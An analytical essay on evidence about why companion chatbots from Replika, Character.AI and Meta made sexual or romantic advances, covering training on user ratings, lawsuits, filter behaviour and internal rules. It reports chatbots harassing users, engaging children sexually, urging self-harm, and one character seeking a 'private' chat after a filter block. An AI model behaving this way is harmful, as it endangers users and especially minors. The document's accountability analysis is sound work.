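Luka's training methods could have produced such a model. Users could rate individual replies with labels such as "love", "funny", "meaningless" and "offensive". In a letter of May 2023, Luka told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it improved its model using these reactions, users' reports of their satisfaction, and short snippets of conversation for context, which it shuffled and stripped of identifying details. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarises the letter.

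Kuyda estimated that 40% of users wanted a romantic partner. If each of them rated twice as many replies as other users did (an invented figure), they would supply 57% of all ratings. If they rated flirtation positively and everyone else rated it negatively, it would still get more positive ratings than negative ones, and training on the combined ratings would make the model more flirtatious. The model could learn to flirt only with users who wanted it if the training data showed who they were. Luka's list of three kinds of data does not include the relationship setting. A snippet may sometimes have made the relationship obvious, but a short one often would not.

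Afsaneh Razi, one of the researchers, told Drexel University that the behaviour was not a malfunction and probably arose because companies train on their users' data without screening out harmful interactions. She and her colleagues did not examine Luka's training data, so this remains a hypothesis. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked Kuyda whether data from sexual conversations was changing how the chatbot behaved with other users. She did not answer the question, saying instead that an app could not serve both a grandmother discussing her family and someone looking for adult chat.

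Even if ratings caused Replika's sexual advances, Luka could have found out that some users objected to them. Its rating system had an "offensive" button, and some reviewers said they had repeatedly downvoted the advances without effect.

### Reading the complaint timeline

Namvarpour and colleagues also plotted the monthly share of reviews that complained of sexual harassment alongside changes in the app. Such complaints go back to Replika's release in 2017, when most of its replies came from scripts and stored text, so large language models cannot have caused all of them.

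Luka began generating replies with GPT-2 in March 2020 and gained early access to the stronger GPT-3 that June. It stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021. By August 2021, according to Kuyda, it was running its own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. The researchers report more complaints after the move to generative models, and suggest that the less constrained in-house model may have contributed. Vice reported in January 2023 that users had been complaining of unwanted sexual advances for almost two years, but the reviews show that the complaints began much earlier.

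A larger surge came around September 2022, when avatars became able to send selfies. At first only female avatars could send erotic ones. The researchers say that male avatars could do so from December 2022, and that the share of complaints peaked at the same time. Elsewhere they date the peak, 2.97%, to December 2023, but they must mean December 2022, since their data end two months before the later date and they place the peak immediately before the press began to report on Replika's sexual behaviour. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* also dates complaints about the free version to late 2022.

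The corrected date makes press attention a less likely explanation for the December peak. Vice's report came out in January, so it could have encouraged complaints only from then on. The advertising is harder to rule out, because PC Gamer's writer noticed the sexual campaign around the time of the peak. The campaign may have attracted new users, or primed existing ones to see Replika's messages as sexual.

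The staggered release of the selfies offers a better test. If the pictures caused the surge, complaints about female avatars should have risen in September and complaints about male avatars only later. But Namvarpour and colleagues do not break down the complaints by the avatar's gender, which many reviews would probably not mention. The December date for male avatars is also uncertain, because it comes from a log compiled by users, and Vice's reporter, writing in January, had tried to get such pictures from a male Replika without success. Luka may have introduced the feature gradually, or the reporter may have tried before its release.

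After Luka restricted sexual features in February 2023, the share of reviews complaining of harassment fell significantly. A filter that blocked sexual messages would have this effect whether the advances came from a script, a sales plan or a badly trained model. Part of the fall may also be an artefact, because PC Gamer reports a huge spike in one-star reviews from users angry about the removal. For example, suppose 30 of 1,000 reviews in one month, or 3%, complain of harassment. If the next month brings the same reviews plus 2,000 about the removal, the share falls to 1% even if the chatbot makes just as many advances. Counting the harassment complaints each month would avoid this problem.

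In 20 of the reviews, longstanding users also said that their earlier experiences with Replika had been better, and some remembered a therapy bot or a kind of virtual pet that had since become sexual. This is a small number of reviews, but these users were describing a change they had experienced themselves, whereas a monthly percentage can only suggest that the product changed.

### The Italian order and the removal

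On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) was mainly about minors. The app asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but did not check their age. It did not block people who said they were under age, and it gave them unsuitable replies. The Garante also cited app store reviews complaining of sexual content. Later that month, Kuyda told the podcast that the app had always been "age-gated", which is hard to reconcile with these findings.

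Users noticed the change to their companions at about the same time. PC Gamer reports that Luka did not announce it. When users suggested anything sexual, the chatbots now replied, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Kuyda said the company wanted to limit the app to "PG-13 romance".

Namvarpour and colleagues treat the removal as a response to the order. Kuyda denied this to Reuters and said investors had not pressed for it either. She told the podcast that Luka could not make unfiltered models safe enough and that the decision had cost the company a little revenue.

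Luka presented the matter differently to the Garante. In a letter of 31 March 2023, it listed the steps it had taken with specific reference to the order. One step limited sexual conversations to users who had been active on 1 February 2023. This suggests that the limit was connected to the order, though a company that wants a regulator to lift an order has good reason to list anything that might help.

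Two facts support Kuyda's account. First, the order did not tell Luka to remove erotic roleplay, and it applied only in Italy, where Luka blocked the app altogether, so Luka did not need to change the companions of users elsewhere to comply. Second, the date Luka chose, 1 February, was the day before the order. If Luka chose it because its new filter had just gone live, the order came too late to cause the removal, but Luka may have chosen it simply because it was the first of the month.

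The order is still a plausible trigger for the removal, since the two came close together and Luka later cited the restriction to the Garante. But the Garante was acting on press reports about Replika, and those reports could have led Luka to change the app even without the order. Either way, Luka acted only after public criticism, roughly five years after it learned of the roleplay and more than five years after users began complaining of unwanted advances. Luka responded much more slowly than Microsoft did when it limited Bing Chat to five turns.

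### What Luka restored and what it kept selling

In late March 2023 Luka partly reversed the removal. Only users who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version of their companion. Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, a Reuters story, quotes Kuyda as saying that the only way to make up for some users' loss was to return their partners "exactly the way they were". Luka would also build a separate app for romantic relationships.

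Kuyda told Reuters that only a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. She gave this figure on a Saturday, after announcing the option on Friday evening, so many users could not yet have heard of it. The figure is therefore weak evidence that few people cared about sexual roleplay.

Subscription numbers are a better guide to how much Luka depended on sexual content, though not a very good one. Four months after Reuters reported 250,000 paying subscribers, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) gave the company's figure as 500,000. If both numbers are right, Luka doubled its subscriptions while refusing sexual roleplay to newcomers. This is evidence that the business could survive without it, but is consistent with Rodichev's claim that the company had used sexual content to increase subscriptions. Luka also continued to charge for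 romance. After the removal, PC Gamer's writer found that the app quickly prompted new users to pay for romantic selfies. In June 2023 Luka offered to return to Italy with a free version and a paid version that was romantic but not sexual. It argued that asking for a payment card would help to check users' ages.

About a year after its 2023 review of the app, the Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* reported that sexual content was available to legacy users only and that the company described its service as for people aged 18 and over. Luka may have changed these rules since. The relationship menu stayed much the same, and the Garante's decision of April 2025 still describes a companion that users can configure as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. (The Garante's *AI* (2025) announced a €5 million fine against Luka, which has challenged the decision.)

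Suggestive advertising for Replika also continued after the scandal. In Facebook's public ad library, Namvarpour and colleagues found advertisements from the summer of 2024 that promoted flirting, roleplay and provocative selfies, with Replika listed as the payer. These advertisements don't show what Luka intended in 2022, but their similarity to that year's sexual campaign casts some doubt on the spokesperson's claim that the campaign was a brief mistake.

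### Where Replika belongs in the grid

The romantic tier, erotic selfies, blurred previews and advertisements were deliberate, because Luka's staff had to set the prices, supply the pictures, write the code and pay for the campaign. Kuyda may well have founded the company for a different purpose, as she says, but that does not make these later decisions accidental.

Sexual roleplay between Replika and adults who wanted it was an *adopted* behaviour. Both insiders' accounts fit this. Users discovered that it was possible, Luka considered stopping it but let it continue, and the company later sold a relationship tier that included it. Since March 2023 it has also been a *permitted* behaviour in a stricter sense, because Luka decided which users could have it and gave those users a switch for it.

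The unwanted advances probably began as *emergent* behaviour. Replika made them to people who had chosen "friend" or "brother" and to people who had said no, and it continued after users had paid. Training on the ratings of a user base with many romance-seekers could produce this without anyone at Luka asking for it. But users had been complaining about such advances in Google Play reviews since 2017, more than five years before Luka restricted them. Luka may have adopted the behaviour, keeping it because it sold subscriptions, or it may have tried to stop it and failed. Rodichev's claim does not settle this, because he spoke of sexting and roleplay in general, not of advances towards people who had asked for a friend. The instructions Luka gave the model in "friend" mode would help answer the question, as would any record of a test in which the company compared subscription sales with and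 without the flirting.

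## Character.AI: what conversation logs can and cannot show

Anyone can write a persona on Character.AI, whereas Luka wrote the one that every Replika user met. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021 and released the app in September 2022. More than 20 million people use it each month, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit against the company and its founders. Several families have also sued over messages, some of them sexual, that their children received from the app's characters.

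Chat records are central to these cases, and they seem to offer more direct evidence than the user reviews researchers had to rely on for Replika. But an ordinary transcript shows only the words that appeared on the screen, and on Character.AI those words can come from several people.

### Who writes a character's reply

Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* explains that someone who creates a character can set its name, voice, description and greeting, then publish it for others to use. The company supplies the language model that plays the character and the filter that checks its messages. The person chatting writes their own messages and can also regenerate the character's replies or edit them. The conversation then continues from whichever version they keep.

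Greetings complicate the question of who made the first sexual turn. Each chat opens with a greeting that the character's creator wrote in advance. Suppose an adult picks a character called "Your jealous ex" and the greeting has him leaning in for a kiss. The chatbot has made the first move, but the words were written by a stranger rather than by the model or the user. The company did not specify this behaviour, but either permitted it or failed to notice it.

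Character.AI has stressed the role of users in creating its characters. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the "user-created Characters" were for entertainment and that every chat carried a disclaimer that the replies should be treated as fiction. Users do create many of the personas, but this explains much less about the replies, because the model writes nearly everything a character says after the greeting. If a creator describes a strict piano teacher and the teacher starts to flirt, the description is unlikely to be the cause.

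Character.AI also decides whether characters by outside authors stay on its site, at least once somebody complains about them. According to the Kentucky complaint, Disney demanded in 2025 that the company remove all Disney characters, alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative, and the company said that it had done so. The complaint also states that Character.AI generated some characters itself.

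### The Setzer case and the edited replies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots, including one that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She and her lawyers argue that the platform groomed and sexually abused him through romantic and sexual conversations, according to Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?*

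Character.AI reportedly responded that Setzer had edited some of the most graphic replies himself. The app lets users edit replies, but the claim was never tested at trial. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* notes that the company and Google settled the case in January 2026.

In a hypothetical roleplay between an adult and a character, the saved transcript contains one explicit reply. The transcript would be identical whether the model wrote that reply unaided, the user rewrote a milder one, or the user regenerated the reply until an explicit version came up.

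Regeneration can greatly affect how often explicit text appears in a transcript. Suppose that at some point in a story the model has a 5% chance of writing something explicit (an invented figure). A user who accepts the first reply will see explicit text 5% of the time. A user who asks for up to ten versions, and stops when an explicit one appears, will get one with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The model wrote the replies in both cases, but the second transcript reflects the user's choices much more than the first. Selection can also work in the other direction, as with AI Dungeon's saved stories. A user who keeps discarding unwanted advances will leave a transcript that understates how often the model made them.

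Because the model continues from the story so far, one early edit by the user could make many later replies more explicit, even those the user never edited. The model's advances may also have come first and shown the user where the story was heading. The order of edits and advances therefore matters more than the number of edits.

Even if the reported claim about some of the most graphic replies is true, it does not show who wrote the other replies, whether the character was already making advances before the first edit, or why the app let a 14-year-old continue such a conversation. The claim also comes from a defendant that controls the records. *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025) reports that Garcia objected in her suit to the company keeping her son's data at all.

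### What a complete log would hold

An outside expert could check the claim if the company had kept the history of each message as well as its final wording.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Original text of each reply, with every edit | Whether the model or the user wrote the sexual words |
| Regenerated replies, including discarded ones | Whether the user was looking for sexual replies or avoiding them |
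| Ratings | Whether the user approved of a reply, and what later training may have rewarded |
| Filter actions, with the blocked text | What the model tried to write, and whether it continued from text the user never saw |
| Times | Which came first, and whether a message arrived without the user having written anything |
| Model version and settings | Which system produced the reply |
| The persona and greeting as they stood that day | What the character's creator had asked for |
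| The age given for the account | What the company had been told about the user |

A high rating shows that the user liked a reply, but not that they had asked for it. Futurism reports that Character.AI uses chats to train its models further. If the company also trains them on ratings, one user's taste for romance could affect the replies that other users get, as may have happened at Replika.

The model version matters because Character.AI has changed its underlying models over time. The Decoder reported that after Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, Character.AI said it would use other firms' language models more and focus on customising them. According to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, it later stopped building its own models and moved to open-source ones. Setzer's chats took place before this change, so testing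 the 2026 app could reveal very little about the model he used. The other cases described below came after the change.

Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), though "every exchange" may not include replies that the user discarded or the filter blocked. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that the company links each chat to the user's profile and IP address and, for users it had flagged, to their risk scores.

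Those scores may reveal more than the chats, which can show that a character made sexual advances to a child but not whether anybody at the company knew. If the company's systems flagged a user because of sexual conversations and the conversations then continued for weeks, the company could hardly claim it had no way of knowing. It would first be necessary to check what the scores measure, since a flag for talk of self-harm would not show that the systems had detected sexual content.

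### Short answers and filtered messages

The Setzer dispute is about whether a user wrote too much of the conversation, while the user in a Virginia case reportedly wrote hardly any of it.

In December 2025 a nurse from Virginia Beach sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over sexual conversations between her 11-year-old son and chatbots that played Whitney Houston and Marilyn Monroe. The Independent's *Mom sues Character.AI after 11-year-old son found sexting with ‘Whitney Houston’* describes the complaint. The boy had received his first phone in November 2024, and his mother believes the conversations lasted a week or two at most. While he was chatting during a long drive, she saw the Houston character write something like "I will always love you" and took it for a reference to the song.

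Her mistake illustrates why a single message is poor evidence. Only the surrounding messages can show whether the character is quoting the line while discussing her career or saying it as a declaration in a chat that has already turned romantic.

According to the complaint, the boy answered eagerly but never with more than a few words or a sentence. Such short answers limit how much of the content he can have supplied and make it much less plausible that he dictated it. In a hypothetical chat with 40 exchanges, a user who writes three words at a time and receives 80 in return contributes 120 of the 3,320 words, or under 4%. Nearly all the detail must have come from the persona, the model's training or the model's own earlier replies.

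The boy's short messages don't rule out that he influenced the conversation's direction. "Yes" and "go on" are short, and a model that has offered the next step in a story will usually continue after either. A user can also steer the story without typing anything, by regenerating replies. Message length can't distinguish between the remaining causes either. A sexual greeting written by the character's creator would produce the same lopsided transcript as a model that plays every celebrity as a lover. These distinctions matter only for explaining why the model wrote what it did, and none of them makes an 11-year-old responsible for the conversation.

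A screenshot in the complaint shows the app cutting off one of the Houston character's messages for breaking the site's rules. The lawyers also argue that the app does not stop the conversation then, and that the bot "is programmed to continue generating" such content until some of it gets past the filter.

A blocked message suggests that the company had not instructed the model to produce this content, since it had written a rule against it and built software to enforce the rule. But the block also shows that the software detected a violation in this particular chat. Somebody at the company had decided what should happen next, apparently that the message would be hidden and the child could carry on. Ending the chat would have been technically simple. Microsoft did something similar when it made Bing users start a new chat after five turns, whatever they had been discussing.

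The screenshot is not enough evidence to say that the chatbot was "programmed" to behave this way. Suppose that a filter catches 95% of forbidden messages and that each attempt is independent (both assumptions are invented). The chance that at least one message gets through is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%, after 14 attempts, and 92% after 50. An imperfect filter can therefore let a forbidden message through in a long conversation, even if nobody designed a way around the filter and the model does nothing to evade it.

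A full log would show what caused each new attempt. The complaint would be close to the truth if the app automatically requested another version from the model within a second of a block, but if the boy tapped a button or typed another word, the app merely allowed him to continue. It would also matter whether the blocked text stayed in the model's input for the next reply. If it did, the model would have continued as if the message had been delivered, and the scene could have become more explicit while the filter hid it.

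Another allegation points more directly to a decision by the company. According to the complaint, when the boy stopped using the app, the bots made an "aggressive effort to regain his attention". If the bots did contact him after he left, they were not replying to anything he had just typed. Ordinary software sent those messages, and someone at the company built it. This would show that the company wanted absent users to return, but not that it wanted to use sexual messages to bring them back.

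Character.AI told The Independent it could not comment on pending litigation, that safety was its highest priority and that its terms required users to be at least 13. Google said Character.AI was a separate company that "designed and managed its own models". The complaint's account of the chats remains an allegation.

### Tests on accounts registered to children

Testers avoid some of these problems because they know what they typed and can record each reply before anyone edits it or a filter removes it.

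Ryan (2026), in *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats*, reports that 50 hours of testing on accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15 produced 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. Ryan credits the tests to the office of New York's attorney general, but this may be a mistake, because the figures appear to be those of ParentsTogether Action, a parents' advocacy group that tested the app in 2025.

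The rate is high enough that one rare malfunction is unlikely to explain it. The company had also been told that these users were children, so it could not argue that it took them for adults. The total is weak evidence about sexual behaviour in particular, because it covers every kind of harm that the testers counted, and Ryan does not separate the types or say how often the character began the exchange. It is also not a base rate, because testers choose which characters to talk to and how long to stay.

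A count of interactions also depends on where one ends and the next begins. If a character makes ten advances in a single scene, that could count as one interaction or ten. Comparing the figure with any other would require the number of chats, the number of characters and the counting rule. Critics of such tests often object that the testers prompted the behaviour, and judging whether they did would require the testers' own messages.

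A single test described in Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* shows how a filter event can appear in the conversation itself. A researcher posed as a 12-year-old, and the character said he was 21. After Character.AI filtered a message during a sexual exchange, the character tried to move the supposed child to a "private" chat, although the chat was already private and the character had no other chat to move to.

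This could be an attempt to evade the filter only if the model had received information about the block, either from the app or from the researcher. Otherwise, the model may have been continuing a pattern from its training text, in which an adult who is grooming a child suggests somewhere more secret. The second explanation is no more reassuring for a parent, but it points to a different fault, in the model's training and in the persona, that a stricter filter alone would not correct.

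### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026. His complaint alleges that the chatbots expose children and other users to "unwanted sexual remarks or advances", take part in sexual conversations and roleplay, and encourage unethical sexual practices.

Only the first of these implies that the chatbot started the exchange. The complaint supports the whole list with a risk assessment published in April 2025 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. For this list, then, the state relies on another organisation's assessment and not on the logs of children in Kentucky.

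The January version blacked out many specific allegations. The state filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026, which Reuters covered in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026). The chats Reuters quoted, which the state dates to 2025, concern self-harm and eating, not sex. According to the filing, at least some of the users were children. Reuters cautioned, in the copy that NDTV carried, that the circumstances in which the chats were produced are unclear. A reader cannot tell what the users had written earlier, which persona the chatbot was using, or whether anyone had regenerated or edited the replies.

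In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had turned aggressive and urged them to harm themselves. The email shows that the company had received a complaint by then, but it cannot prove what the chatbot wrote. A similar email about sexual advances would help to show when the company learned of them.

In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour in October 2026 and could not. The company had introduced new safety measures in the meantime and may also have changed its model. The failed attempt is some evidence that the app had improved, but almost no evidence of how it behaved in 2025.

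Kentucky's complaint relies mainly on the founders' own words as evidence of their intentions. In a January 2023 podcast, Shazeer compared the work to alchemy and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". Kentucky presents this as recklessness towards children. The remark is poor evidence that anyone specified sexual behaviour, since Shazeer was describing a product whose uses he had deliberately left open. But it makes romantic or sexual uses harder to treat as a surprise. A founder who invites people to use a human-sounding character however they like can expect some of them to want romance or sex, and the company did have a filter for such content.

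### The limits on minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It set a deadline of 25 November and limited minors' chat time until then (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*). The company called these "extraordinary steps" in a statement quoted by Giella (2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

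The announcement came a year after Garcia's lawsuit. The ban was still a costly step for an app popular with teenagers, and a company that wanted sexual conversations with minors would have been very unlikely to take it. But the ban does not show whether the company had tolerated such conversations until the lawsuits became too expensive.

The ban is weaker evidence about the cause of the behaviour than Replika's removal of erotic roleplay, because it changed who could talk to the chatbot rather than what the chatbot would say. If complaints from minors fell afterwards, it could be because fewer minors were chatting, even if the model was just as likely to make advances as before.

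Kentucky also disputes how much the ban achieved. The state alleges in its complaint that children could still get in with a false date of birth, and that a newer feature, Stories, let minors set up scenes between characters, some about explicit and romantic relationships. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general raised concerns that the limits were voluntary and incomplete and that a future owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

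### Who will hold the records

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and was looking for a buyer. Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the company warned it might have to shut down the platform if it didn't find one.

In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale of chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General said that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data, and would be free to resell the chats.

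On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed less than three weeks earlier, had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Adults' chats would move with the platform so that users could continue them. The company denied that it was selling to a data buyer and said it would not transfer any accounts or data of users under 18.

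The sale was not yet final. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and on 3 December the objecting states and a consumer data watchdog asked for a week's delay, according to Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

If the sale goes through on these terms, it will split the evidence between two companies. The buyer will own the models, which an expert would need to rerun a conversation. The minors' chats, which matter most in the lawsuits, will stay with a bankrupt company that has sold its main business. The announcement does not specify whether that company will keep or delete them. Some children's chats may go to the buyer anyway, because a 13-year-old who gave a false date of birth may be recorded as an adult.

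Deleting the minors' chats would protect their privacy but could destroy the only record of who wrote what. Users can request an export of their data, so families could keep their own copies. A copy would settle a dispute like the one over Setzer's edits only if it included the earlier versions of each reply, the blocked messages and which model generated them.

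## Meta AI: what written rules and staff messages show

Records of a chatbot's conversations with children rarely show what its developer had decided beforehand. For Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, some evidence of those decisions is public. Reuters obtained the company's internal rules for its chatbots in 2025, and a lawsuit revealed staff messages the following year.

Meta offers two kinds of chatbot inside its apps. Meta AI is a general assistant that can use various voices, including celebrity voices that Meta paid to use. The others are companions with personas written by Meta or by users. Replika users have to download a separate app, but Meta's chatbots appear in the same inbox as messages from friends.

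### The Content Risk Standards

The rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", is more than 200 pages long. Reuters described it in August 2025, in a story Dawn also ran as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), and Meta confirmed its authenticity. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) called documents of this kind some of the best documentation of how such systems can be expected to behave.

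These rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. One entry gave a sample message from an eight-year-old user, a reply admiring the child's appearance, and the reason the rules permitted it. The rules did not allow a chatbot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. That wording leaves out teenagers, though another passage may have covered them.

### A drafting error or a policy?

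Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them early in August 2025. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualising children and sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently and said such conversations with children should never have been allowed.

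"Erroneous" could mean several things. A drafter may have written something nobody meant, for example by putting a sample reply in the wrong column. The drafter may have meant it, but the people who approved the 200 pages may have missed it. Or everyone may have agreed to a policy that Meta now disowns, and regretted it once reporters asked about it.

The document is hard to explain as a drafter's slip. The general rule, the sample reply and the stated reason all agree, and the limit for under-13s makes sense only if somebody had considered where romantic talk with children should stop. Senator Ed Markey pointed out in a letter to Meta that such examples recur in the document, although the company officially bars children from its platforms. Whoever wrote the entry about an eight-year-old evidently expected some children to get past the age limit. The drafters also took care elsewhere, ruling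 out nude images of Taylor Swift and suggesting that one request for a topless picture be answered with an image of her holding an enormous fish.

An oversight by the people who approved the document is harder to rule out, since they may have signed off a long rulebook without each reading every entry. Stone may also be right that other company policies prohibited these conversations, but if two rules conflicted, the one the trainers used shaped the chatbot. Jeff Horwitz, who reported the story for Reuters, described the standards as an "operational document" that Meta used to train the model (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*).

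A product change is better evidence of Meta's policy than the wording of its rules. Horwitz had reported on the chatbots earlier, in *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (The Wall Street Journal, April 2025). After the newspaper showed Meta test chats in which its assistant had joined in sexual roleplay with accounts registered to minors, the company created a version of Meta AI for teenagers' accounts that refused to go beyond kissing. Meta's staff had just been given good reason to consider how the assistant should behave with teenagers, and they apparently still let it play a romantic scene.

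This is close to the line in the rulebook, and Meta put it into a product about four months before calling the rulebook's examples an error. However, the rulebook's example concerned a much younger child, and Meta may have wanted a stricter version and failed to train one.

Earlier drafts of the document could show whether Meta included the passage deliberately or by oversight. Senator Josh Hawley (2025) demanded every draft, marked-up copy and final version, as well as the guidelines for the people who evaluated replies. An oversight would be plausible if the passage was added late and nobody commented on it, but if Meta's lawyers argued over the wording through several versions, the company clearly chose it.

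### From a permission to a reply

The rules affect a chatbot through people who judge its answers during training; the chatbot does not look them up before it replies. Horwitz told Hendrix that staff would not adjust the model because of an answer that counted as acceptable, even if the answer was a little unfortunate.

The table uses the formula from OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment, which weights each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), to illustrate how scoring changes the probabilities of an invented model's replies to one message. In this example, an acceptable reply has a score r of 0, an unacceptable one has −5, and β = 1. In the last column, the developer also rewards romantic replies with a score of +2.

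| Reply | Before training | Romance unacceptable | Romance acceptable | Romance rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 80% | 99.8% | 84% | 42% |
| Romantic | 15% | 0.1% | 16% | 58% |
| Explicit | 5% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

Meta's training may have worked differently, but any method that penalises only unacceptable replies will have a similar effect. Training almost eliminates romance if raters reject it, but leaves the model about as romantic as before if they accept it. In this example, the model becomes slightly more romantic because the other two kinds of reply replace the explicit ones. The romantic tendency therefore persists without anyone having taught it. Ratings that favour warmth may also make the model more romantic, and nothing in the rules would counteract them.

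On this evidence, romantic talk with children was *permitted* behaviour rather than specified behaviour. Meta's standards called it "acceptable" but did not instruct the chatbot to play a child's romantic partner, so a chatbot that changed the subject whenever a child flirted would still have complied. The document included a caveat that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The entry about the eight-year-old concerned an answer to a user's message, so it clearly permitted the chatbot to respond in this way, but less clearly permitted it to make the first move.

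### The exemption for romantic roleplay

The Content Risk Standards do not explain why Meta relaxed its rules, but The Wall Street Journal traced the change to 2023, when Meta still strictly limited racy conversation. At Defcon, a hacker conference, contestants tried to make various companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was much less likely to misbehave than its rivals, but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. According to people familiar with the episode, Meta loosened the limits and exempted romantic roleplay from its ban on explicit content.

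This exemption is better evidence of intention than a gap in the rules would be. A gap may only mean that nobody thought of the problem, but someone writing an exemption has to notice that a ban covers certain content and decide to allow it.

It is less clear whether Meta was responding to demand or creating it, because that depends on whether users were already seeking romance when Meta made the exemption. The Journal reported that the product team had tried to steer people towards holiday planning, sport and homework, but that people still mainly used the chatbots for companionship, often with romantic overtones.

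The people who described the exemption also said staff had warned that it would give adults access to sexualised characters presented as minors, and give children access to chatbots that would join in sexual roleplay. Meta went ahead, and safety staff then lobbied to stop characters from posing as minors and to keep underage users away from sexual roleplay. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companionship chatbots to older teenagers, but agreed late in 2024 to bar accounts registered to teenagers from user-created characters. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.

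Most of this account comes from people the Journal did not name, and the claim about Zuckerberg's anger after Defcon came secondhand, through his product managers. The account of the 2024 decision has better support, because the Journal also cited documents from the time.

### The New Mexico messages

Other evidence about these decisions came from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in December 2023 over child safety on its platforms. Meta had to hand over internal emails and messages, and a filing made public on 26 January 2026 quoted some of them. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described the filing, and Newsmax carried the same story.

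The headline attributes the decision to Zuckerberg, but the documents the state cited include no message or memo written by him. The table separates what the writers thought or did from what they reported about him.

| Date | Writer | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Making romantic under-18 characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible" | His own view |
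| In reply | Antigone Davis, global head of safety | Safety staff should push to block adults from creating such characters, because this sexualises minors | Her own view |
| February 2024 | An employee whose name is redacted | Zuckerberg wanted explicit conversations blocked for at least younger teenagers, and no romance between adults and under-18 characters | Second-hand |
| 20 February 2024 | Unnamed writer of a meeting summary | Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than staff had proposed, and "racier" conversation for adults | Second-hand |
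| March 2024 | Two employees | Staff had pushed for parental controls, and the leaders of the generative AI group refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision | First-hand about the request, second-hand about Zuckerberg |
| Not given | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions | His own view |

Sinha and Davis objected to adults having romantic conversations with child characters. Their messages are not evidence that staff had warned about chatbots flirting with real children. Clegg, writing about teenage users, asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" sexual interactions and predicted a backlash. His email shows that a senior executive foresaw sexual use by teenagers, but not that he had seen it happen or expected the chatbots to start it.

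The meeting summary is hard to interpret without the proposal that Zuckerberg reportedly thought too strict. The phrase "less restrictive" could describe a fairly cautious policy if staff had proposed banning every kind of flirtation with adults, but it would be much more damaging if they had proposed only to protect minors. According to the summary, he also wanted to frame the matter around "choice and non-censorship", which suits a policy for adults better than one for 13-year-olds.

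Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents. He said that even the ones it selected showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. This is a fair reading of the first February message, but Meta is relying on an employee's report of what Zuckerberg believed, as the state does when it quotes the meeting summary. Anyone who accepts second-hand accounts as evidence that he wanted limits should also accept them as evidence that he wanted fewer limits than his staff did.
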